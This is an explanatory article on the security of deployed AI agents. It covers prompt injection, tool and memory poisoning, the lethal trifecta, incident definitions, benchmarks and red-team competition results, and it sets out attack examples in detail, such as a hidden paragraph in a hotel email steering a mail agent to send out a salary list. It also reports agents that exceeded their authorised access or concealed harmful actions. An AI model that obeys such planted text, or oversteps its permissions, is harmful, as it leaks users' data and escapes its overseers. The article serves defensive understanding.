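# The security of AI agents in deployment: attack surface, incident reporting and surveys of readiness

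## What an AI agent is and what counts as a security incident

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, with limited human direction. A language model is a program that responds to text by producing more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A tool is a function the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a mailbox, a shell or a payment service. Firms use agents to write and run code, browse websites and handle customer requests such as refunds. These agents read material that strangers wrote and act with permissions their user or operator gave them, so someone who misleads an agent can use it to copy files or move money. The same trick on a chat model, which only returns text to its user, would produce a wrong answer. Work on agent security studies how such attacks succeed, how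 often they do so in practice, and how well organisations can prevent them or limit the damage.

Definitions of an AI agent differ. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, reserves the term for systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use, and calls a system a workflow if a programmer's code fixes the sequence in advance. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), a paper on incident reporting that draws on 23 specialists, starts from an EU description and distinguishes agents by what they are assigned. An agent receives a goal that takes many steps, while other AI systems receive a task that they can often finish in one or a few interactions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) treats the difference as one of degree. It rates systems on seven scales, including memory, tools and who determines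 the workflow, and places a simple chatbot at the bottom of each. Many products sold as chatbots now search the web or remember earlier conversations, which puts them somewhere in the middle.

### The agent loop

Suppose a firm tells an agent to pay the supplier invoices that arrived this week. Software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the tokens available to the model: the request, descriptions of the tools and any notes from earlier sessions. The model then generates a plan and a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a mailbox search for "invoice". Because the model cannot open the mailbox itself, ordinary code runs the search and adds the result, say seven emails with attachments, to the context. The model runs again on the longer context and generates another call, perhaps to open the first attachment. Later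 calls might look up the supplier and then contact the payment service. Each result shapes the next call. The loop usually ends when the work is done, but developers often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds, and can make the agent pause for a person's approval at chosen points.

In a chat exchange, the clerk would paste in an invoice, ask whether the amount looks right, read the answer and decide what to do, so a person could notice something odd before any payment was made. In the agent loop, the model issues the payment order itself, and no one reviews it first unless the developer has built in an approval step.

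To do this work, the agent needs credentials: passwords, keys or access tokens that a mail server or bank will accept. It can act as a particular user, with all of that user's permissions, or have its own identity with separate permissions. Pustozerova and colleagues want investigators to know which identity was used for each tool call, because a payment the agent makes under the clerk's name looks to the bank like a payment by the clerk.

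Memory is whatever the agent stores for later use. In some systems it lasts for only one session, but in others a note the agent saved on Monday can affect what it does on Thursday. Agents can also delegate work to other agents. In one common arrangement, a central model splits the job among other models, so the component that calls the payment service may have received its instruction from another agent rather than a person. If the payment is wrong, the fault may lie with whoever gave the original order, an agent along the way, a tool, or data that one of them read.

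### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to services such as mailboxes and databases. It spares developers much of the work of writing separate code for each connection. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and announced its donation to that foundation in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). In the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, a host is the application that contains the model, a client is the connector inside it, and a server is the service at the other end. Servers offer data, prompt templates, and tools.

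A tool call can be short. The sample that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published with its July revision contains a method (call a tool), a tool (search), one argument (the word "otters"), the protocol version and the client's identity. A server can also reply that it first needs something from the user, such as a confirmation, and the client then sends the call again with the answer attached. Developers can choose to use this to have a person approve a deletion or a purchase before it happens.

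Anyone can write an MCP server, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 in the company's directory. So an agent may combine a model from one company with tools from several others and run inside a firm that wrote none of the code.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that the model follows them against the wishes of its user or developer. In direct prompt injection, the attacker's instructions arrive through the user's input channel. The attacker may be the user, such as someone typing to a company's customer-service agent, or may have added a line to text that an innocent user submits.

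Indirect prompt injection places instructions in content that the agent fetches. One of the seven invoices might contain a sentence, in white text on a white page, with instructions to forward the past month's mail to an outside address. The agent routinely opens attachments, so the sentence enters its context alongside the clerk's request. If the model treats the sentence as an instruction, the next tool call forwards the mail. The attacker needs no password or direct access to the firm's systems. Kim and colleagues classify this attacker as the most constrained in their scheme and as highly realistic.

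Attackers can plant text in other places too. Tool poisoning puts instructions into the name or description of a tool, which the model reads when it selects one, or hides harmful code in the tool itself. Memory poisoning puts instructions or false facts into the agent's stored notes. Malicious data injection, as Kim and colleagues call it, uses false data without any instructions. For example, if an invoice shows the wrong bank account, an agent that pays it as asked sends the money to a thief. People fell for this kind of fraud long before there were agents, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands would not detect it.

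### From a flaw to a loss

Public discussion of agent security often runs together five things that the invoice agent can keep apart.

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. Here, the vulnerability is that text in an attachment can steer an agent that has permission to send mail anywhere. Security organisations number many known flaws in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). EchoLeak, a flaw involving the data that an agent handles, is CVE-2025-32711. A CVE number identifies a flaw but doesn't indicate whether it has harmed anyone. Vulnerabilities in agents can also be hard to locate because, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, they may arise from the way components interact even when every component performs as expected.

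An exploit is a working method of using the flaw. It becomes a demonstrated exploit when somebody, typically a researcher with a test account, sends the doctored invoice and receives the forwarded mail. This proves that the attack works under the conditions of the test, but nobody outside the test has lost anything.

The international standard that Pustozerova and colleagues follow defines an attack as an *attempt* to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authority. Failed attempts count, so a security company that diverts a thousand doctored invoices to a spam folder can truthfully report a thousand attacks.

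In an incident with realised harm, someone actually suffers a consequence, such as when a fraudster uses the forwarded mail to empty an account or customers find their details on sale. Some cases fall between an attempt and a realised harm. The agent has sent the mail and an outsider holds a copy, but nobody knows of any damage. Security specialists would call the mailbox compromised, but whether this counts as an incident depends on the definition in use.

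An agent can cause an accident without any attacker, for example if it reads a decimal point as a thousands separator and pays a supplier a thousand times too much. The firm loses money as it would in a theft, but a defence against prompt injection would not have prevented the loss. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers both accidents and attacks by sorting causes into system-related factors such as training data, contextual factors such as a prompt injection, and cognitive factors such as a misunderstood request.

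### Security and safety

Pustozerova and colleagues adopt a distinction between security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. Agents complicate conventional security reporting in several ways, because it assumes that an attacker exploits a flaw and the operator of the flawed system is the victim.

When the invoice agent forwards the mail, the attacker has defeated the firm's security, but much of the harm may fall on customers who have never heard of the agent. An agent can also be the intruder. Pustozerova and colleagues cite incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Such an incident is a safety failure for the developer and a break-in for the system's owner. A coding agent can also write insecure software that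 a human attacker exploits months later, when the incident may look like any other.

The hardest case to classify is an agent that does what it is told. For example, an authenticated employee tells the agent to send him the payroll file, and it does. Whether this counts as a security incident depends on the threat model, which defines whom the system is meant to withstand. The agent worked correctly if its designers trusted every logged-in employee, but it failed if they meant it to enforce limits on what employees can see.

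### Two definitions of an incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has supplied the definition that much AI policy work uses. As Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set it out, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

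- injury to people's health, psychological harm included;
- disruption of the running of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD counts financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. Misuse counts as use, whether or not it is intentional. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, which includes near misses. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) kept the definitions of both incident and hazard in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*.

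*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes events from incidents. An event is any observable occurrence on computing equipment, such as a login attempt, a software update or a response to a transaction request. Analysts then work out which of the harmful-looking events are incidents. The guidance uses the definition in a US statute, under which an incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or of the system that holds them. A breach of the law or of security policy also counts, as does the imminent threat of one. An incident doesn't have to cause a loss. One of the guidance's examples is an attacker who obtains administrator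 credentials at a software provider and so puts customers' data at risk.

Neither document works through a case like the invoice agent, so the sorting below is a reading of their wording.

| Event | OECD | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Attachments can steer the agent; nobody has used this | Hazard | No incident |
| A researcher exploits the flaw in her own test mailbox | Hazard, through the flaw it reveals | No incident, since she has authority |
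| A doctored invoice arrives and the agent ignores it | Hazard (near miss) | Event; an incident if it put data in imminent jeopardy or broke law or policy |
| The agent forwards internal mail to a stranger; no loss is known | Hazard, or incident if the leak breaches privacy rights | Incident |
| A fraudster uses the mail to empty an account | Incident | Incident |
| The agent misreads an amount and overpays | Incident | Usually an operational error; an incident if it broke security policy |

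Leaving aside the doubtful cases, two of these six rows count as incidents under each definition, but only one counts under both. Two organisations could therefore experience the same events in a year and, in good faith, report different incidents. The choice of definition also matters in law, where the EU's AI Act bases its duty to report serious incidents on harm, not compromise, and in the catalogues, whose editors apply their own rules.

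Incidents can also be hard to identify from security logs. An agent compromised by prompt injection calls its usual tools with valid credentials, so each logged event may look normal. For agents that operate a web browser, the log may record only a click on part of a page, when an investigator needs to know that the agent approved a payment.

There are several kinds of evidence on agent security, but none measures how often agents cause harm. Analysis of an agent's architecture identifies the routes an attacker could take. Controlled attacks measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in a test that reach the attacker's stated goal. Observation of deployed systems can show what attackers try and what agents do outside a test. Surveys estimate prevalence, the share of organisations that report at least one incident in a period, and readiness, which is how far organisations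 can prevent, notice, stop and reconstruct an agent's harmful actions. Case reports explain how a particular incident unfolded, and catalogues list the incidents that became known. Calculating an incident rate would require counting incidents under a single definition and dividing by a measure of exposure, such as agent-years or completed tasks.

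## How acting for a user widens the attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence it or extract something from it. An agent has a larger attack surface than a chat model. Comparing what each can do with the same malicious message shows why, even without incident data.

### One email, two systems

An office manager organising a conference receives an email that appears to come from the hotel and asks her to confirm the number of guests. Below the signature and a long quoted thread, the attacker has added a paragraph telling AI systems to find the latest salary list, send it to the hotel's accounts address and archive the email.

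Suppose she pastes the email into a chat model and asks for a draft reply. The model reads the paragraph along with everything else and may well follow it, but it has no salary list and no way to look for one. The worst it can do is write something misleading, such as a note that the hotel needs the salary list before it can confirm the booking. The manager might then find the file, attach it and send it without questioning why a hotel needs her colleagues' salaries, but the attack can't succeed unless she does.

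Suppose a manager has a mail agent that can read her inbox, search her files and send messages from her account. She types "deal with this morning's mail" and goes to a meeting. One email about a hotel booking contains a paragraph of instructions from an attacker, and the model treats these instructions as part of its task. Without the manager ever opening the email, the agent finds the salary list in her files and sends it to the attacker. It then confirms the number of guests, archives the email and reports only that it has answered the hotel.

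Each of these harms depends on a particular capability. If the agent could not open the inbox by itself, the attacker would need the manager to paste the message in. Without the file search, the agent could leak only what it found in her mail. Without the send tool, the salary list would stay in the context, and she might see it in the agent's answer and question it. Archiving does no harm by itself, but it makes the theft harder to notice.

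Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven scales and make a similar division when they link those scales to risks. Outside content, memory and tools give an attacker more places to enter. When the model chooses its own workflow, bad input has more chances to redirect it. The sensitivity of the data, the range of actions and the user interface determine how much harm an attack can do. In the example, the attack enters through the inbox, and the send tool makes the theft possible.

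The interface belongs with the consequences because it can send data out by itself. A model can put private text in a web address. If the chat window fetches that address automatically, to show an image for instance, the request carries the text to whoever runs the server. A product that its maker regards as a plain chat model may therefore leak data through a channel that nobody thinks of as a tool.

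### Where the added exposure comes from

In the chat case, the manager decides what the model reads. The agent also reads incoming email, so anyone who knows her address can put text in front of it. Attackers can also reach it through web pages, attachments and replies from tools. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls the underlying fault trust inversion. Developers usually intend their own instructions to have the most authority, followed by those of the firm that runs the agent, then the user's, and finally text from the outside world. But most agents place tool results in the context without marking how far the model should trust them, so the model may follow a stranger's email instead of the manager's request. This diagnosis fits the hotel email, but Chu goes too far in tracing every attack on tool use in the survey to the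 same fault. That category includes attackers who use agents to break into other people's systems, where the agent may be doing exactly what its user wants.

When an attacker tricks a manager's mail agent into sending him the salary list, the file leaves through the manager's own account. The mail server checks that the access token is valid and that she may send mail, and both are true. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by the computer scientist Norm Hardy. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, which had permission to write in a system directory because it kept statistics there. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of a file in that directory that held billing records. The compiler overwrote the records, which the user had no right to change, because the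 system could not tell whose authority lay behind a particular write. Similarly, the attacker cannot open the salary list himself, so he uses an agent that can. Giving the agent a separate account with fewer rights would limit the damage, but the attack would still work as long as that account could both read the list and send mail to strangers.

If an agent has memory, an attacker can plant an instruction in one session that takes effect in a later one. The paragraph might ask the agent to remember that the hotel's accounts department receives the salary list every quarter. Nothing leaves the firm that day, but when the manager asks the agent in July to send out the quarterly figures, the agent retrieves the note as background and sends the list to the attacker. Chu describes a similar invented case, in which a customer sends a helpdesk agent a receipt with an instruction in microscopic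 print and the agent approves a fraudulent refund six weeks later. Each session's log looks routine, so an investigator has to connect the two sessions. Deleting the original email doesn't remove the instruction, because the agent has saved its own copy.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, records separately where an attacker plants material and what later activates it. The review found 34 attacks on memory or on document collections that an agent searches, and 31 of them take effect when the agent retrieves the planted material.

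An attacker can also poison a tool, which doesn't require sending an email. If the firm connects the agent to a room-booking tool that outsiders wrote, the tool's description could include an instruction to copy all outgoing mail to the tool's maker, and the model reads that instruction before the user types anything. Truong-Le and colleagues describe tools that behave well while someone is checking them and change afterwards, so inspecting a tool at installation gives limited assurance.

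Some agents also accept skills, which are packages of written guidance for a task, sometimes with programs included. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model chooses the tools as it works, so one skill can lead to different actions depending on the context, the model and the task. This contradicts a common belief that a skill fixes a sequence of steps. It also means a reviewer can't tell from reading a skill what the agent will do with it.

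Delegation separates an instruction from its origin. If the mail agent passes the hotel's request to a finance agent, the finance agent receives a message from the mail agent and may never receive the original email. A digital signature would not help, because it would prove only that the mail agent sent the message. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed a version of this with a mock investment assistant. Customers could speak only to a coordinating agent, but they could ask it to pass their text to the specialised agents behind it and so extract those agents' instructions and tool descriptions.

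Finally, a person checks the agent's work less often, and the manager may read only a closing report. Developers can build in an approval step, but a manager who has to answer forty questions a day will probably stop reading them. Pirch and colleagues expect the same approval fatigue that permission requests cause in phone users. The question can also mislead her, because the model that writes it may be the one the attacker has manipulated. For example, "Send the document the hotel asked for?" would describe the action accurately without revealing that it is a theft.

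### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker can write, and has a way to send data out. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, however easily the model is fooled. If the agent cannot reach anything private, the attacker gets nothing of value. If it reads only what the manager wrote herself, the attacker cannot give it instructions. If nothing can leave the firm, the salary list stays inside even when the model tries to send it. A developer can therefore check for the combination on a diagram of the system, without estimating how often the model follows planted text.

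A mailbox is a difficult case because it has all three properties even without file search. It holds private messages, strangers can write to it, and it can send messages out. Other outbound channels are easy to miss, since a calendar invitation to an outsider or a request for a web page can carry data just as an email can. Dividing the three properties among several agents does not help if those agents pass data and instructions to one another.

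The rule covers only data theft. An attacker who wants the agent to delete the conference files doesn't need a way to get data out, and an attacker who wants it to send a payment to the wrong account may not need any private data.

### Harm without an injected instruction

Agents can also do damage when nobody has planted an instruction. Suppose the mail service offers outside programs either full access to a mailbox or none. An agent that only needs to read and draft mail can then also delete it, and when the manager asks it to clear out old threads, it deletes the correspondence about a contract still in dispute. Similarly, if an employee asks in good faith for the payroll file and the agent fetches it with the manager's rights, the agent is again a confused deputy.

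Unit 42 states that prompt injection is "not always necessary" to compromise an agent. It built an investment assistant on two open-source frameworks and ran the same nine attacks on both versions. It traced most of the weaknesses to insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools rather than to the frameworks. In one attack, a customer reaches another customer's data by changing the reference in a request, because the tool does not check who owns the data. A better-behaved model would do little to fix this, and the only remedy Unit 42 lists is scanning the tool for flaws. In another, a customer asks for "news" from an address on the firm's internal network, and the web-reading tool opens it. Web developers have long known about both faults. Unit 42 still counts prompt injection among the relevant threats in all nine cases, which suggests that it uses the term broadly, and its parent company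 sells protection against such attacks.

Agents also act on details that their models make up. If the manager asks the agent to send the list to "Anna in accounts" and it guesses the address, the file may reach a stranger. Attackers can exploit such errors without altering the agent's input. Kim and colleagues describe criminals who find out which package names models tend to invent, publish malicious software packages under those names and wait for a coding agent to install one.

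### The OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit community known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software, has produced a similar list for agents. It says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list's ten categories.

| Category | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to achieve |
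| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked or inherited credentials let the agent exceed its intended scope |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool or other component that the agent loads is malicious or compromised |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Text in ordinary language leads the agent to run an attacker's code |
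| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted notes alter the agent's behaviour later |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect a group of agents |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through linked automated steps and does more damage at each |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful |
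| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose or conceals what it is doing |

The categories overlap. The hotel email attack begins as goal hijack, becomes tool misuse when the agent sends the file, and also counts as memory poisoning if the agent saves a note. Anyone using the list to count attacks would first have to decide which of these categories to count.

Some of the risks on OWASP's list for AI agents can arise without an attacker. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* names ambiguous instructions as one cause of tool misuse, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* adds excessive privileges. OWASP's separate list for language-model applications covers excessive privileges under "excessive agency", which means that a system has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. Excessive agency ranks third in the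 2026 edition, according to *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026).

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the risks on the agentic list are not theoretical, and they name an example for six of the ten, but none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or the exploitation of human trust. An example may also be a flaw rather than a loss, as EchoLeak was when it received its CVE number. The list is a reasonable guide to what a developer should check, but it gives no evidence that the first risk occurs more often than the tenth.

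### Layered frameworks

A list of attack types doesn't tell a developer where to put a defence. Chu makes this complaint about OWASP's list for language models, where attacks with the same label can need quite different remedies, and proposes to sort attacks by the part of the system they strike. The survey divides an agent into seven layers:

- Foundation: the trained model itself.
- Cognitive: the model's planning and reasoning during a task.
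- Memory: whatever the agent stores and retrieves.
- Tool execution: calls to tools, and the results that come back.
- Coordination: messages between agents.
- Ecosystem: the models, packages and MCP servers that others supply.
- Governance: the logs and oversight that let people establish what happened.

A second scale measures the time between when an attack is planted and when it takes effect. Some attacks take effect within a single run of the model, some later in the same session and some in a later session. The slowest class has no time limit and includes hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model to appear on a trigger, as well as gradual drift with no planted instruction. The theft by email targets the tool layer and ends within a session. The saved note moves the attack into the memory layer and across sessions, so a defence that monitors one session at a time will miss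 it.

Chu placed 116 papers on the resulting grid of 28 cells, some in more than one cell, for a total of 144 placements. Of these, 105 concern attacks that take effect within a session. Only nine fall in the six cells that combine the last three layers with the two slower classes, where Chu locates the most severe threats. Chu judged the severity rather than measuring it, and one person did all the coding. None of the benchmarks in the survey covers an attack that crosses sessions, so their results don't measure how well an agent resists one.

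Truong-Le and colleagues sort attacks by cause instead. They identified 284 distinct attacks and put each into one of eight classes. The largest classes are attacks on tools and MCP (70), prompt injection (57), and malicious skills and other supplied components (51). They count an instruction in an email and a similar one on a web page as one attack, since both exploit the model's failure to keep instructions apart from data. An attack that could not work without the saved note goes under memory poisoning, so the attacker can move the hotel email into that class by adding one sentence.

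### A new problem or an old one

Researchers disagree about how much of this is new. Chu opens the survey by claiming that the threat surface of agents "is not the LLM threat surface scaled up", and adds that the threats have no direct analogue in traditional software security.

The best argument for this view is that permitted actions can do harm in combination. The manager allows her agent to search files, read them and send mail, and every call during the theft stays within those permissions. Chu uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a series of authorised calls whose combined effect exceeds what anyone meant to authorise. A control that examines one call at a time approves them all. The delay through memory makes this worse, because the relevant calls may be weeks apart.

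Chu also gives a short proof that defences do not carry over between layers. If a defence reads data from only one layer and an attack's harmful content appears only in another, the defence receives the same input whether or not the attack takes place, so it cannot detect the attack. For example, a filter on what the manager types does not read the hotel's email. The proof is sound, but it follows almost directly from the definitions and applies only to attacks that stay in one layer. The hotel's paragraph passes through a tool result and the context, and perhaps into memory, so a filter at any of those points might catch it. Chu notes elsewhere in the survey that dangerous attacks often cross several layers.

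Pirch and colleagues take the opposite view, that operating-system researchers worked on most of these problems decades ago. An operating system such as Linux can't rely on its users' good sense, because they make mistakes and open malicious attachments. Instead, its kernel checks each program's requests for files and other resources, and programs can make those requests only through a fixed set of system calls. In the comparison, the model is the untrusted user, the software that runs the agent is the kernel, tools are system calls, skills are programs and the context is working memory. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend that developers assume an attacker can make the model produce anything, and put the controls in the surrounding software, where they work whatever the model produces.

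For the mail agent, this means a sandbox (a closed-off environment) where it can open only certain folders, and a filter that lets it send mail only to certain recipients. Then, even if the hotel's paragraph completely deceived the model, the salary list would not reach the attacker.

To see how far existing agents follow such principles, Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and three related systems. They left out coding agents, whose makers control the environment more tightly. They tried sixteen attacks, some through a malicious skill and others through messages from a person with access to the agent. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All sixteen succeeded against OpenClaw, and at least seven succeeded against each of the other systems. All four agents gave one user's secret to another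 user who asked for it, and all four could be made to message outsiders. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, prevented attackers from rewriting the agent's code or stealing credentials, but they could still extract its system prompt, the standing instructions its developers wrote. Old defences therefore helped where developers had applied them, but whether they worked depended on the details of how they were applied.

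The experiment suggests that the choice of model matters. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an openly available model. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, the number of successes fell from sixteen to five. They did not adapt their prompts to GPT-5.5, so a determined attacker, who would adapt them, might succeed more often. Even so, a model that refuses malicious instructions gives some protection to a firm that has not yet built proper controls.

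Pirch and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison fails at one point. A computer can mark part of its memory as data, and the processor will then not execute anything stored there. Nobody has a dependable equivalent for language models, which receive instructions and data as one stream of text.

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because an agent can differ greatly from a chat model and still resemble an operating system. But Chu's claim that traditional software security has no direct analogue is hard to sustain, because the confused deputy dates from 1988 and Chu likens the delayed memory attack to a delayed form of SQL injection, a long-familiar attack in which text typed into a form becomes a command to a database.

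The operating-system view also has a gap. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to a user who falls for a phishing email, but operating systems have never solved phishing. An operating system doesn't stop the manager from sending the salary list to a convincing stranger, because she is allowed to read the file and send mail. It wouldn't stop an agent with her permissions either. To prevent this, the software around the model would have to determine whether the file should go to that recipient as part of the task.

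In practice, both approaches would cut the agent's permissions to the minimum, label text from outside as untrusted and avoid relying on the model alone. A firm that followed Pirch and colleagues would then start with established controls, namely limits on folders and recipients, separate sessions for separate users, and logs that the agent cannot alter. A firm that followed Chu would also audit saved notes across sessions and examine sequences of calls.

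A list of approved recipients stops the theft in both March and July if the attacker writes from an unknown address, but not if he has taken over the hotel's real account, which the manager approved months ago. In that case, only a check that follows the data from the salary folder into the outgoing message would stop the theft. Pirch and colleagues suggest this kind of tracking for future designs, but did not find it in the agents they tested.

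The established controls seem like the better place to start, because they block the simplest attacks and engineers know how to build them. Chu's argument is stronger about what will remain once those controls are in place. Neither approach has been tested much. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. The sources had directly assessed the safeguard in 278 of these, and the reviewers rated the protection as strong in 32.

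### How often attackers use these routes

An architectural analysis can identify a possible attack route and the capability that opens it, but not how often attackers use it. That depends on how many agents have the necessary permissions, how often their models follow planted instructions, and whether attackers have an easier method. In the example, an easier method might be to phone the payroll office and pretend to be the finance director.

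Counts of published attacks don't fill the gap either. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their counts reflect the literature, not how common or severe the attacks are in practice. Researchers write about what is new and what they can demonstrate, so a routine permissions mistake may cause losses every week but appear in few papers. The number of known attack routes also depends on who counts them. The two people who coded the sources for that review recorded 280 and 251 attacks before resolving their differences, and only 164 attacks appeared in both sets.

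## What controlled attacks on agents have measured

In a controlled attack, researchers give an agent a simulated mailbox or website, plant an instruction in it and record whether the agent follows it. They know how many attempts they made, so they can calculate a success rate, which can't be done from a list of possible attack routes. Published rates range from zero to nearly 100%. Some models resist better than others, but the rate also depends heavily on who attacks, how many attempts they are allowed and what the researchers count as success.

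### How researchers build a test

A test of the mail agent from the hotel example needs a legitimate task ("deal with this morning's mail"), a planted instruction (the paragraph that asks for the salary list) and a way to check whether the attack worked. The most reliable check is to look in the simulated mailbox afterwards and see whether the salary list went to the attacker's address. The agent's own report is poor evidence, because the agent may say it is sending the file and then fail, or send the file and mention only the hotel booking. Researchers should also run the task without the planted paragraph, because an agent that can't manage a mailbox at all will look secure when it is only failing to send the file.

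Two benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases) from 2024 set the pattern for later work. AgentDojo contains 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email and online banking, and 629 security cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) points out that AgentDojo checks the resulting state of the simulated environment rather than relying only on the agent's text. InjecAgent pairs each of 17 tools that a user might call with each of 62 attacker cases, for a total of 1,054 combinations. In every combination, the attacker's instruction arrives in a tool's reply.

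*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) audited an injection benchmark and found two errors. The benchmark's software planted the attacker's text only if a free-text field matched one of four exact phrases, and for 39 of the 43 attacks it did not match. The agent never received those attacks, but the software still counted each run as an attack trial, which made the agent look safer than it was. The software also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent called the tool the attacker wanted, whatever the agent did with it. A mail agent that ignored the attacker's text and sent an ordinary reply would count as compromised, because it had used the send tool. Nobody could have found either error by reading the results, because the software kept only the overall percentages.

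Even when the software works, a phone agent may never see the attack, because two agents can take different routes through the same task and open different screens. *MobileProbe* (2026) found that when researchers reused a location chosen for a different agent, 10.8% to 15.7% of the attacks never came into view, depending on the agent tested. Choosing the location from each agent's own route cut this to between 3.6% and 6.0%.

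Some outcomes are hard to check with a program, so researchers use another language model to judge them. That judge also reads the planted text, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) cites work on computer-operating agents which found that the judge could be manipulated by the injections it was scoring.

### What counts as a success

Researchers calculate the attack success rate by dividing successes by attempts, but they differ in how they count both.

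An attack passes through stages, and a test can count success at any of them. WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, measures both whether planted text diverts the agent and whether the agent then completes the attacker's goal. The developers of AgentPoison, a method of planting entries in an agent's memory or document store, also measured two stages. Shahriar and colleagues give these figures:

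| Test | Partial success | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| WASP | Up to 85.7% (intermediate: the text diverts the agent) | 16.7% (end-to-end: the agent finishes the attacker's task) |
| AgentPoison | 81.2% (the agent retrieves the planted entry) | 62.6% (end-to-end) |

WASP measured how often agents began following an attacker's instructions and how often they completed the attacker's goal. The first figure is five times the second, a gap that WASP calls "security by incompetence". The tests included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. A more capable agent that began following the instructions as often would probably complete the goal more often, so the lower figure offers little reassurance.

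The choice of judge matters for similar reasons. In one test from *INFUSE* (2026), a fake audit notice in a command's output told a coding agent to check its cloud credentials. The agent exposed them, which a program could confirm. In another test, a language model judged the agent compromised because its later commands adopted the attacker's framing, but the program found no stolen file or altered credential. Most disagreements between the two judges were of this kind. The program's count is probably better for estimating losses, but developers looking for early signs of weakness have reason to check the language model's count too.

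### Two public competitions

Competitions pay people to invent new attacks that a fixed benchmark doesn't include. The security company Gray Swan ran the Agent Red Teaming Challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsors including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Attacks hidden in the agent's data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. For forbidden actions taken through a tool, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants found working attacks on every model for every behaviour they tried to provoke.

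The published average success rate for both routes together was 12.7%, but participants succeeded in about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The published rate is probably higher because it divides by user sessions, and a participant could make several attempts in one session.

Gray Swan's next competition on agents dealt only with indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message tells the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. For an attack to count, the agent generally had to take the harmful action and give a final answer that hid it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for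 Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

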